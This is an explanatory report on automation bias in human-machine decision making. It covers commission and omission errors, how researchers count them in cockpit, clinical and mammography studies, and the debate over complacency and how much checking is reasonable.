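# Time pressure, cognitive load and commission errors in human-machine decision making

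## Automated aids and the two errors they can cause

An automated aid gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include cockpit warnings, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and military systems that classify aircraft. Such aids often improve decisions, but when an aid is wrong, its user sometimes follows it even when information that would expose the mistake is available. Researchers first studied this problem in aviation and later in medicine, industrial control and military command. Many of them suspect that people follow incorrect aids more often when they are hurried or have several things to do at once, and combat combines both conditions.

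### One aircraft, two displays

Suppose an air-defence operator is watching the airspace around a naval base. She is following eleven radar tracks (a track is a radar system's running record of one moving object), answering radio calls from two patrol aircraft and preparing a report for her commander. A classification aid compares each track's speed, height, course and identification signals with stored profiles, and it labels one track "hostile". A second display shows the same aircraft climbing along a civil air route and transmitting a civil identification code, a few minutes after a scheduled departure from a nearby airport. The aircraft is an airliner. Reading the second display would take her perhaps fifteen seconds.

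If she reports the track as hostile or fires on it, she makes a commission error, which means acting on an aid's wrong advice even though available information contradicts it. Checking the second display before she acts would be verification, which means consulting the underlying information to test the advice.

In the opposite case, the aid fails to label a hostile aircraft as it approaches. The second display shows the aircraft leaving the air route and descending towards the base, but the operator, seeing no label, does nothing. This is an omission error, a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not report it.

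Both definitions require that contradicting evidence was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat this requirement as part of the concept. If the second display had been broken, the operator might have fired on the same airliner for the same reason, but she would have had no evidence against the label, and the fault would lie with the aid or whoever put it into service. The requirement also means that a careless habit can go unnoticed for a long time, because an operator who never looks at the second display makes no commission error as long as the aid's labels are correct.

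She may make the error because she never looks at the second display, or she may look, see the civil code and follow the label anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person does not consult the evidence, and strong automation bias when the person knows of the evidence and still follows the aid. They liken the weak form to negligence and the strong form to deference. The difference matters for preventing the error, because a rule that makes the operator open the second display would do little to help an operator who has already read it and trusts the label more.

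Errors are harder to classify when the operator had no time to look at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, even when contradicting evidence is present. This is sensible as a judgement about blame but awkward as a research definition, because it excludes errors above some level of workload and so prevents researchers from asking whether heavy workload causes automation bias. It is cleaner to count the act as a commission error whenever the operator could have reached the evidence, and to ask separately whether anyone could fairly have expected her to do so.

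### What the aid puts in front of the operator

An alert draws attention to a condition, such as a new track inside forty miles. A diagnosis, such as "hostile", states what the condition is without proposing a response. A recommendation, such as "engage", proposes a response.

These differences reflect a broader one between information aids and decision aids. An information aid gathers and organises evidence. It might show the aircraft's height, route and identification code side by side and leave the conclusion to the operator. A decision aid proposes an action. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist prominent in this field, and his co-authors proposed a finer scheme with four stages that a machine can support: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Information aids support acquisition and analysis, and decision aids support selection. A system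 that also carries out the decision, with no person deciding, is not an aid in the sense used here.

The "hostile" label is a form of analysis, but it can work much like a recommendation when standing rules attach a response to it, because accepting the label then largely determines the response. Jovchevski and colleagues, summarising Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, report that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends specific actions instead of only supporting analysis. One plausible reason is that an operator can follow "engage" without seeing the contradicting evidence, which she would see if she had to combine height, route and code herself.

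### Reliability, reliance and compliance

Reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is right. Reliance is the degree to which a person's decisions follow the aid, whether or not it is right. Over-reliance is following the aid when proper use of one's own information would have led to a better decision. Heavy reliance is therefore not a fault in itself. If the flight schedules on the second display were usually out of date, the operator might do better to follow the label, and if the label then turned out to be wrong, her error would be bad luck rather than over-reliance.

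A single figure for reliability can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 tracks cross the operator's screen in a month and 20 of them are hostile. The aid labels 19 of the 20 hostile tracks "hostile", along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, so its reliability is 95 per cent, but only 19 of its 68 "hostile" labels are correct, or 28 per cent. Of the 932 tracks it left unlabelled, all but one are harmless. The label still raises the chance that a track is hostile from 2 per cent to 28 per cent, which is a very good reason to check the second display but a poor reason to fire.

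In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as there is no alert. In the radar example, a well-calibrated operator would comply cautiously, because most "hostile" labels are wrong, but would rely heavily on the absence of a label, which is almost always right.

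The distinction between compliance and reliance goes back to earlier work by Joachim Meyer, and Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) examined its implications in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. An aid's designer usually chooses how readily it gives an alert. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high threshold produces more misses. In theory, false alarms should weaken compliance, so that people respond to alerts more slowly or stop responding. Misses should weaken reliance, so that people keep watching the raw data themselves and have less attention left for their other tasks. Dixon and colleagues concluded, however, that frequent false alarms weaken both, while misses appeared to weaken only reliance.

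In these terms, a commission error is a failure of compliance and an omission error is a failure of reliance. Much of the wider literature uses "reliance" for both behaviors. From here on, this report also uses the word for both acting on an aid's alerts and doing nothing in their absence.

### From incident reports to a research subject

The concern began with pilots and air traffic controllers. In April 1976 NASA opened a confidential system for anyone in aviation to report hazards. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, described the first three months, which brought 1,464 reports, about 62 per cent of them from pilots and other aircrew. They observed that growing automation, in the air and on the ground, had brought problems with warnings and alerts, and that people might not yet fully understand the harm these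 problems could cause. They announced studies of these problems. Voluntary reports can establish that a kind of mishap occurs but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported or ended well.

Four years later, Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, collected accidents and incidents that showed the problem more clearly. In one, a Texas International DC-9 was accelerating for take-off at Denver. At about 150 knots, as the nose was due to lift, the stall warning came on and shook the control column. Airspeed and pitch readings were normal, but the crew believed the aircraft was about to stall and abandoned the take-off. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before.

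By the definition above, this looks like a very early example of a commission error under time pressure. It also shows how hard such cases are to judge. The instruments contradicting the warning were in plain view, but the crew had only a split second to decide, and the alternative was to continue in an aircraft that might not fly. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

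The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in December 1972 were distracted more than rushed. A landing-gear light had not come on, and they became absorbed in taking the bulb unit apart and trying to reassemble it. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was descending in a slow spiral into the Everglades. The case resembles an omission error, though not perfectly, because an altitude alert did sound and the cockpit recorder picked it up.

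Wiener and Curry drew research questions from these events. They asked when operators treat an alarm as their main source of information instead of a backup, and when operators check whether an alarm is valid. They also asked whether the "smart" alarm systems then under discussion, which would filter and rank warnings, would become too complicated for anyone to check and so lead operators to rely on them too much. That question from 1980 applies even more to a present-day AI system that summarises intelligence reports. Their design guidelines also contain an early form of the workload hypothesis. They wrote that monitoring generally comes second to tasks that events force on the operator, so designers should keep task demands low enough to leave time for it.

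The terminology became settled in the 1990s. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as an operator voluntarily switching it on or off, and distinguished this from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often invite disuse by setting an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is; the same arithmetic applies to the 68 "hostile" labels. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. Commission errors fall under misuse, but a measure that reduces misuse by making operators more suspicious of an aid can also increase disuse.

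The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term automation bias. In 1996 they defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on work with Mosier, Skitka explained the concern behind the term, which was that aids introduced to reduce human error may instead create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it. Skitka's definition of a commission error already included both following a directive without verifying it and following it despite contrary indications.

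Later usage of "automation bias" is looser. The policy paper *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. That describes an outcome, whereas Mosier and Skitka described a process in which the aid's output replaces the person's own search for and weighing of information. This report uses the older definition because it is more useful for asking about causes. A related term, complacency, means checking an aid less than a stated standard requires, whether or not an error follows.

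### Three proposed causes

Researchers first offered three explanations for automation bias, which are compatible with one another but lead to different expectations about busy and hurried people.

One explanation for the bias is that people save mental effort. Psychologists have long described humans as "cognitive misers", who think no harder than a task seems to demand, and relying on a label that is usually right is easier than comparing two displays. Jovchevski and colleagues trace this view to Mosier, Skitka and their co-workers, who attributed the bias more to the limits of human information processing than to any belief about machines. If they are right, extra tasks and shorter deadlines should increase commission errors, since both make checking harder.

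Another explanation is that people see the machine as an authority. They may trust its judgement over their own, because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them, and so discount what their own instruments show. An operator with this attitude could read the second display without hurrying and still accept the label, so more time would not help her much, and time pressure might not make the error more likely.

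The remaining explanation is shared responsibility. People often put in less effort when others share the task, and an operator may treat the aid as a colleague who has already done the checking. Skitka's group asked volunteers whether their aid had let them "off-load responsibility". If this explanation is right, it should matter a great deal who must answer for the decision, and a busy operator may be more willing than an idle one to hand part of it over.

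To choose among these accounts and judge the claim about combat, we need to know how often people make commission errors and how often they misjudge the same cases without an aid. We also need to know whether people who verify less make more of these errors. If most people who made them had already seen the contradicting evidence, a lack of checking cannot be the main cause. Extra tasks and shorter deadlines need separate tests. A hurried operator might rely on the aid's label, but she might equally follow her own first impression and ignore the aid, in which case time pressure would reduce commission errors. Even if either kind of pressure increases these errors among students at a simulator, the same may not hold for trained crews who work in teams, under rules of engagement, with lives at stake.

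## What counts as a commission error and how often they occur

An operator makes a commission error when an aid's advice is wrong, she acts on it, contradictory information is available, and she could have understood that information. Researchers can arrange all these conditions in advance in a laboratory, but any of them may be in doubt elsewhere. Published error rates depend heavily on how researchers treat the doubtful cases.

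### The four conditions in hard cases

Advice that names a category is wrong if the category is wrong, as when an aid labels an airliner "hostile", but advice given as a probability is harder to call wrong. If an aid gives many tracks a 70 per cent chance of being hostile and 70 per cent of them are, it has not malfunctioned, even though the other 30 per cent are harmless. Researchers who study such aids have to choose a cut-off above which they treat the probability as advice to act.

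Contradicting information counts as available only if the person could have reached it in time. The air-defence operator needs about fifteen seconds to read the second display. If she must decide within ten, she cannot check it, so her mistake is not a commission error. It is one if she has a minute, even if she also has two radio calls to answer, because she still has time to check. Experiments on time pressure therefore have to give participants enough time to check, or they cannot measure commission errors.

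Jovchevski and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Lavender, a system that the Israel Defense Forces used in Gaza to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some of these targets within a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias. If so, the fault lies mainly with whoever decided how quickly the analysts had to work.

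The operator must also have been able to understand the evidence. A civil identification code, for example, is useful only to someone trained to interpret it. This condition is harder to apply in medicine, where the evidence against a wrong suggestion is often the X-ray itself, and a junior doctor may miss what a specialist would see in it. A fair standard is what someone with the same training could have concluded at the time.

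Suppose next that the operator misreads the second display and decides that the airliner is hostile before the label appears. The label then matches her judgment, and she reports the track. Strictly, this is not a commission error, because she would have done the same without the wrong advice. But an observer of a single case sees only that her action and the label match. Researchers can separate the two kinds of mistake only over many cases, by measuring how often people make the same mistake without an aid.

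The last hard case is advice that was likely to be right but turned out wrong. Suppose the label is right 95 per cent of the time, the second display, which relies on old flight schedules, is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two disagree. If hostile and harmless aircraft are equally common and the two sources err independently, the odds that a "hostile" label is correct are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or nearly five to one. An operator who follows the label will be right in 83 per cent of such conflicts. In the other 17 per cent she makes a commission error without over-relying on the aid. If only 2 per cent of aircraft are hostile, the same conflict leaves a 9 per cent chance that the track is hostile, so following the label would usually be wrong. Experimenters can avoid the problem by telling participants that one source is never wrong.

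### Four ways to count

Four measures are common, and they can give very different results for the same behaviour. Suppose the operator judges ten tracks, all of them airliners, and the aid wrongly gives each one a 90 per cent chance of being hostile. She studies the second display, writes down her own estimate, sees the aid's figure and then gives a final estimate. She reports every track she puts above 50 per cent.

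| Track | First estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 34 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 42 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 40 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 60 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 70 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 | −0.5 |

She ends up reporting tracks 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the raw rate of following wrong advice is 40 per cent. This is the easiest figure to collect and to misread, since she had already judged tracks 8 and 9 hostile before she saw the aid's advice.

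The drop below the manual baseline deals with that. Her first estimates can serve as the baseline here, although many experiments use a separate group without the aid. She would have reported three tracks on her own and reported four with the aid, so her accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, from 70 to 60 per cent. This drop is the best measure of the overall harm from the wrong advice, but it is a net figure. The advice came with two new mistakes (tracks 6 and 7) and one correction (track 10), which offsets one of the mistakes.

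A negative consultation is a correct first judgement that the person reverses after wrong advice. The operator made two, which is 20 per cent of the tracks, or 29 per cent of the seven she first judged correctly. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a thesis on software that advises doctors, Goddard (2012) calls this the clearest measure of automation bias because it leaves out people who were wrong from the start. However, people sometimes change a correct answer merely because they look again, so the measure needs a control group that reconsiders without advice. Goddard found that studies often reported negative consultations only incidentally, without controlling for this effect. The measure also requires a first judgement, and asking for one makes the person examine the evidence. An operator who would normally never open the second display has to open it, so the experiment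 misses the error she would have made by not looking.

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the aid's advice. It is the final estimate minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first. On track 6 she moved from 30 to 60 when the advice was 90, which is halfway, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Her average is 0.24.

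The measure is sensitive because it picks up shifts that change no decision, such as those on tracks 2 and 9, but it does not count errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave it 0.54. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the divisor is then zero. Some researchers set negative values to zero, which would raise the operator's average to 0.29. Others use a variant based on absolute distances, which stays between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the change. It would score track 10 at 0.25, as if the operator had moved towards the aid, when she moved away from it.

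### The cockpit experiments

One of the earliest experiments, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), put pilots through a simulated engine emergency. The automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist complied, while 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. Only the difference of 50 percentage points can be attributed to the automated checklist, and its wrong advice may not account for all of that difference, because the checklists also differed in format.

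The next well-known result, which has no comparison group, comes from *Automation Bias*, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998. Airline pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, the researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down the engine.

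In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, they had made a commission error, even if an unnecessary shutdown does less harm than a fire. The evidence against a fire was the absence of other signs, which a pilot can overlook more easily than a gauge reading that contradicts the message.

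Some pilots also remembered signs that had never appeared. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) describes this "phantom memory" in the 1998 study and in another from 2001. Pilots recalled several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier attributes this to experience, which can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. Such false memories make it hard to learn why a commission error happened, because a pilot who never looked at the other indicators and one who looked but misjudged them may both sincerely report that the indicators agreed. Interviews after an accident cannot reliably distinguish the two, so researchers need records of what people looked at.

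The 1998 study also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, Mosier and colleagues found that pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

The most detailed numbers come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka published in 1999 with Mosier and Mark Burdick, a NASA researcher, and described in a report to NASA. The students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed scripted messages that announced events and told them what to do. The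 researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them could not be defended as the best choice.

The session contained 100 events. On six of them the aid failed to report something that needed a response, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 per cent of them. All but one participant made this error at least once, and 23 per cent of participants followed all six directives.

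Skitka and her co-authors had no baseline for these errors, because students without the aid received no directives to follow. They regarded a comparison as logically impossible. That seems too strong, since one could count how often unaided students press the same button when nothing calls for it. The rate would probably be very low, because on the six events that the aid missed, unaided students failed to respond to only 0.18 on average, compared with 2.44 for students with the aid. The aid therefore probably accounts for most of the 65 per cent figure, though the experiment did not measure how much.

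Students who made more commission errors agreed more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility (a correlation of 0.66) and that it had helped them respond accurately (0.59). The 39 people who answered did so afterwards, so these correlations cannot show whether the views came before the errors. The students also underrated the aid, putting the accuracy of its directives at 82 per cent when it was 94, so a belief that the aid was perfect does not explain the errors. The aid was useful on balance, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

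In a second experiment, 144 students followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong directives, or 54 per cent. Having a partner to help watch the instruments made no significant difference.

### Where the 26 per cent comes from

Papers on medical AI often state that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues credit the figure to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but Goddard first calculated it. Goddard's systematic review was also published as a journal article, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011).

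Goddard pooled four studies from 1995 to 2009. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer-generated interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in drug orders that were either handwritten or computer-generated. When the computer's output was wrong, people who had it made 231 errors in 427 decisions (54 per cent), compared with 172 in 407 (42 per cent) for people without it. The ratio of the two risks, after weighting the studies, was 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

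The increase is 26 per cent of the baseline risk, or roughly 12 percentage points. The baseline is high. In the oldest study, from 1995, the cases were difficult, and 70 per cent of readers with no computer report made the error in question, compared with 87 per cent of readers with a wrong report. The 87 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of near-total deference to the computer.

The figure's confidence interval is also less reliable than it seems, because thirty physicians supplied 360 of the 834 decisions and one physician's decisions are not independent of each other. The drug-order study compared two ways of writing an order, which is quite different from a machine offering a diagnosis. All four studies predate current AI. The figure is decent evidence that wrong computer output misled clinicians in tasks like these, but a poor basis for predicting how often it would mislead anyone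 else.

Negative consultations look rarer still in older clinical studies. Goddard found four similarly designed studies in which clinicians answered, consulted a computer system and answered again. They changed correct answers to wrong ones in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In the 1999 study by Charles Friedman and co-workers, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in 6 per cent of cases and gained one in 12 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7 per cent among pathology experts using a present-day AI.

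These percentages refer to all cases, including those where the clinician did not start with a correct answer. In a 2005 study by Johanna Westbrook and co-workers, clinicians were right 29 per cent of the time before they used the system, and they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7 per cent of all cases, so they gave up about a quarter of their correct answers.

### Mammograms, old aids and new

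The evidence from breast cancer screening is weaker and more puzzling. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines an aid that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the reader to decide whether to recall the patient for tests. Earlier studies had concluded that on average the aid either helped or made no difference. The 2009 paper reports that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. An average effect near zero can therefore hide real harm, just as track 10 hid a mistake in the invented data.

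They also found that the harm could occur even when people distrusted the aid, and they did not think complacency could explain it. But their analysis concentrates on missed cancers, which are omission errors, so it provides little evidence for any particular rate of commission errors. False marks may be fairly easy to resist in this task. Goddard cites a 2001 study in which the aid's false marks generally fell on different features from those that mislead human readers, so the readers could dismiss them without much trouble.

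A later experiment with a different kind of advice found a much larger effect. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

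The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers is between cases with right suggestions and cases with wrong ones, so it includes any help the right suggestions gave and is not a drop below a manual baseline. Even so, specialists who could see the image gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, which is hard to explain by difficult cases alone.

Language models differ from all these aids because they supply reasons along with an answer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent and confident language plausibly makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but this has not yet been directly tested. In a randomized trial described in a May 2026 review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians who made diagnoses with an advanced language model were significantly biased towards its answers, including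 the wrong ones.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (September 2026) summarises a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when a correct answer became incorrect. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A clinician who feels more confident after changing a correct answer to an incorrect one has no obvious reason to recheck it.

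### Why the rates range so widely

The rates above range from 6 per cent to nearly everyone, and much of that spread comes from using different denominators. The 65 per cent in Skitka's experiment is a share of only the six events with a wrong directive. The clinical studies count reversals roughly as a share of all cases. Counted that way, over all 100 events, Skitka's rate would be 4 per cent, the lowest of the group.

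Procedure also matters. The clinicians in the consultation studies committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the pilots and students received the advice during other work and could act on it without forming their own view. The second arrangement should produce more errors, and it is much closer to conditions in an operations room.

The advice and the evidence also differ. Airlines train pilots to treat a fire warning as urgent, while the students faced no penalty for an unneeded button press. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, and where an interface encourages people to accept its output by default. The rate may be moderate in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's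 wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. Goddard notes that studies rarely state how reliable the aid was, although reliability presumably affects how readily people follow it.

No single commission error rate can therefore be applied to a command post, and a higher raw rate under time pressure would not by itself show that pressure makes people more susceptible to wrong advice. Suppose operators err on 10 per cent of hard tracks without an aid and on 40 per cent with wrong advice, and that under a short deadline these figures rise to 30 and 60 per cent. The error rate with wrong advice has risen by half, but the advice adds 30 percentage points in both conditions, so the deadline has only made people worse at the task. To show that pressure increases susceptibility, an experimenter has to measure performance with and without the wrong advice,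 under both short and relaxed deadlines.

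## Complacency and the reasonable amount of checking

An air-defence operator who reads the second display before accepting every label will make few commission errors. She will also fall behind on her other tracks and leave radio calls unanswered, and one of those calls may matter more than the label. Some checks are therefore not worth making, and anyone who calls an operator complacent for skipping a check has to say how much checking would have been enough.

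### From a state of mind to a way of behaving

Early writers treated complacency as a state of mind. In 1981 Earl Wiener defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) cites both this and an older definition from NASA's incident-reporting system, which refers to self-satisfaction and an unjustified assumption that all is well. Nobody can observe an index of suspicion directly, and Prinzel notes that researchers did not agree on what complacency was or how to measure it.

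More recent definitions concern behaviour. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three elements in most of them: a person monitors an automated system, does so less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. If the third element means that complacency exists only where an error has followed, then complacent people make more errors by definition, and no experiment could test the claim. It is better to read it as an expected consequence. Checking less than a sound standard requires makes bad outcomes more likely over many cases, even if no error follows in a particular one.

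Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to depend on the aid when the outcome is uncertain, and it doesn't always determine whether an operator checks. She may trust the label completely but still read the second display because her orders require it, or distrust the label but skip the display because two radio calls are waiting. A commission error is an outcome, and it can happen even when someone checks properly but misreads the display. Laziness is a motive, and it is a poor description of most of this behaviour. Merritt and colleagues see complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to competing manual tasks, so a complacent person may still be working hard.

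### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had been finding complacency without good evidence for it. They noted that a person cannot read two displays at once. A reliable aid seldom fails, so checking the evidence behind it usually reveals no problem, and the operator's attention is usually more useful elsewhere. It is therefore rational to check only occasionally, but an operator who does so will sometimes be looking at something else when the aid fails. A missed failure alone does not show that she checked less than she should have.

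If a gauge stays in the red for ten seconds when something fails, and the best schedule is to check it every thirty seconds, an operator who follows the schedule perfectly will miss two out of three failures.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), one of the studies that made the subject popular, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people who were also doing other tasks detected far fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Complacency may well be the explanation, but detection rates cannot establish this without a standard for how often those people should have checked the automation.

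The weak step in the argument is the inference that infrequent checks are enough because failures are rare, which ignores how serious a failure would be. Surgical teams count their instruments after every operation, although one is seldom missing, because leaving one inside a patient is so serious. The final step holds however serious a failure would be, since even a person who checks exactly as often as she should will eventually miss one.

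Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to first work out the best rate of checking, and to call people complacent only if they checked less often than that. Moray later called people who check at the best rate "eutactic" and those who check more often "sceptical", so on this view people can also check too much.

One proposal is to derive the rate of checking from sampling theory, which specifies how often one must measure a changing signal to track it. The basic rule is at least twice in each cycle of the signal's fastest swing. If a gauge's needle takes at least ten seconds to swing up and back, the operator must look at it about every five seconds. Six such gauges, at half a second per look, take up 60 per cent of her time. If she also has a steering task that takes half her time, she cannot do both in full, and she will miss some failures however conscientious she is.

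The rule suits needles that drift at a known speed and is hard to apply to much else. A "hostile" label is right or wrong from the moment it appears and does not drift. To verify it, the operator has to read and weigh several pieces of information for perhaps fifteen seconds. The rule also ignores stakes, so it requires as many looks at a cabin thermometer as at a fuel gauge that moves at the same speed. Even with plain dials, when people look depends partly on where the pointer is and how fast it is moving, rather than on a fixed timetable. That is a sensible way to save effort, so someone who looks less often than the rule requires may be doing nothing wrong.

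Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing penalties in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then looked for the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which suggests that a more reliable aid does not always justify fewer checks. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, but their monitoring improved over time. A growing false sense of security should have made it worse, so Bagheri and Jamieson took the improvement as evidence against complacency as the explanation. People who were still learning how to divide their attention would produce the same pattern.

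### What a check is worth

A simpler standard is available for a single piece of advice. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that a label is wrong, a 0.9 chance that reading the second display would reveal the mistake, and a cost of 100 units if the operator follows a wrong label. The units can stand for anything, provided that the same units measure the cost of checking. If she does not check, her expected loss is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. If she checks, she will still miss one wrong label in ten, so her expected loss is 0.5 units plus the cost of the check. Checking therefore pays as long as it costs less than 4.5 units. In general, she should check when

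(chance the advice is wrong) × (chance a check reveals it) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking.

The main drawback of a check is that it takes fifteen seconds she could have spent on something else. On a quiet night, a second of her attention might be worth 0.1 units, so a check uses up 1.5 units. With eleven tracks on the screen and two calls waiting, a second might be worth 0.4 units, and the same check uses up 6.

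| Situation | Chance label is wrong | Cost of error | Value of a check | Price of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.05 | 100 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Busy | 0.05 | 100 | 4.5 | 6 | No |
| Busy, graver error | 0.05 | 1,000 | 45 | 6 | Yes |
| Busy, less reliable label | 0.10 | 100 | 9 | 6 | Yes |

An operator who stops checking when she becomes busy may therefore be acting reasonably, even though she will make more commission errors as a result. But this conclusion is easily reversed. If checking means a loss of 6 units, it becomes worthwhile again once the loss from an error exceeds about 133 units, or once the chance of a wrong label rises above 6.7 per cent. If the possible error is shooting down an airliner, it is hard to imagine radio calls important enough to justify skipping the check. A stronger reason to skip it would be that the aircraft might attack during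 those fifteen seconds.

Pressure can also lower the value of a check. If she reads the second display in a hurry and catches a wrong label only half the time, the check is worth 2.5 units instead of 4.5. A check can also lead her to reject a correct label. If that happens in 2 per cent of checks on correct labels, and each such mistake also loses 100 units, the original check is worth only about 2.6 units.

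The first number in the formula is the chance that this particular label is wrong, not the aid's overall error rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, 49 of the 68 "hostile" labels were wrong, so a check on a "hostile" label is worth about 65 units, easily enough to justify one even in a busy hour. A check on an unlabelled track is worth only about 0.1 units. The harm from a missed attacker would have to exceed about 1,550 units before such a check made sense even on a quiet night. Skipping a check is therefore much easier to justify when there is no alert than when an alert reports something rare.

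The formula omits one benefit of checking because it treats each label separately. An operator who never opens the second display cannot learn that the aid has become less reliable. If the chance of a wrong label rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the value of each check would rise from 4.5 to 18 units without her knowing. People revise their estimates of an aid's reliability with experience, but the estimates often lag behind its actual state. Occasional spot checks can reveal such changes, so they can be worthwhile even when the formula would not justify any single check.

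How much checking is reasonable also depends on whose stakes are considered. The students in Skitka's experiment lost nothing by following a wrong directive, so for them hardly any check was worth the effort, even though they checked far too little for a real cockpit. Such a result can show complacency by the standard an airline would set without showing that the students behaved irrationally.

### The charge that complacency is a folk model

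Other critics wanted to drop the concept altogether. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is an idea from everyday psychology presented as science. They objected that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure, that nobody can prove it false, and that people readily apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

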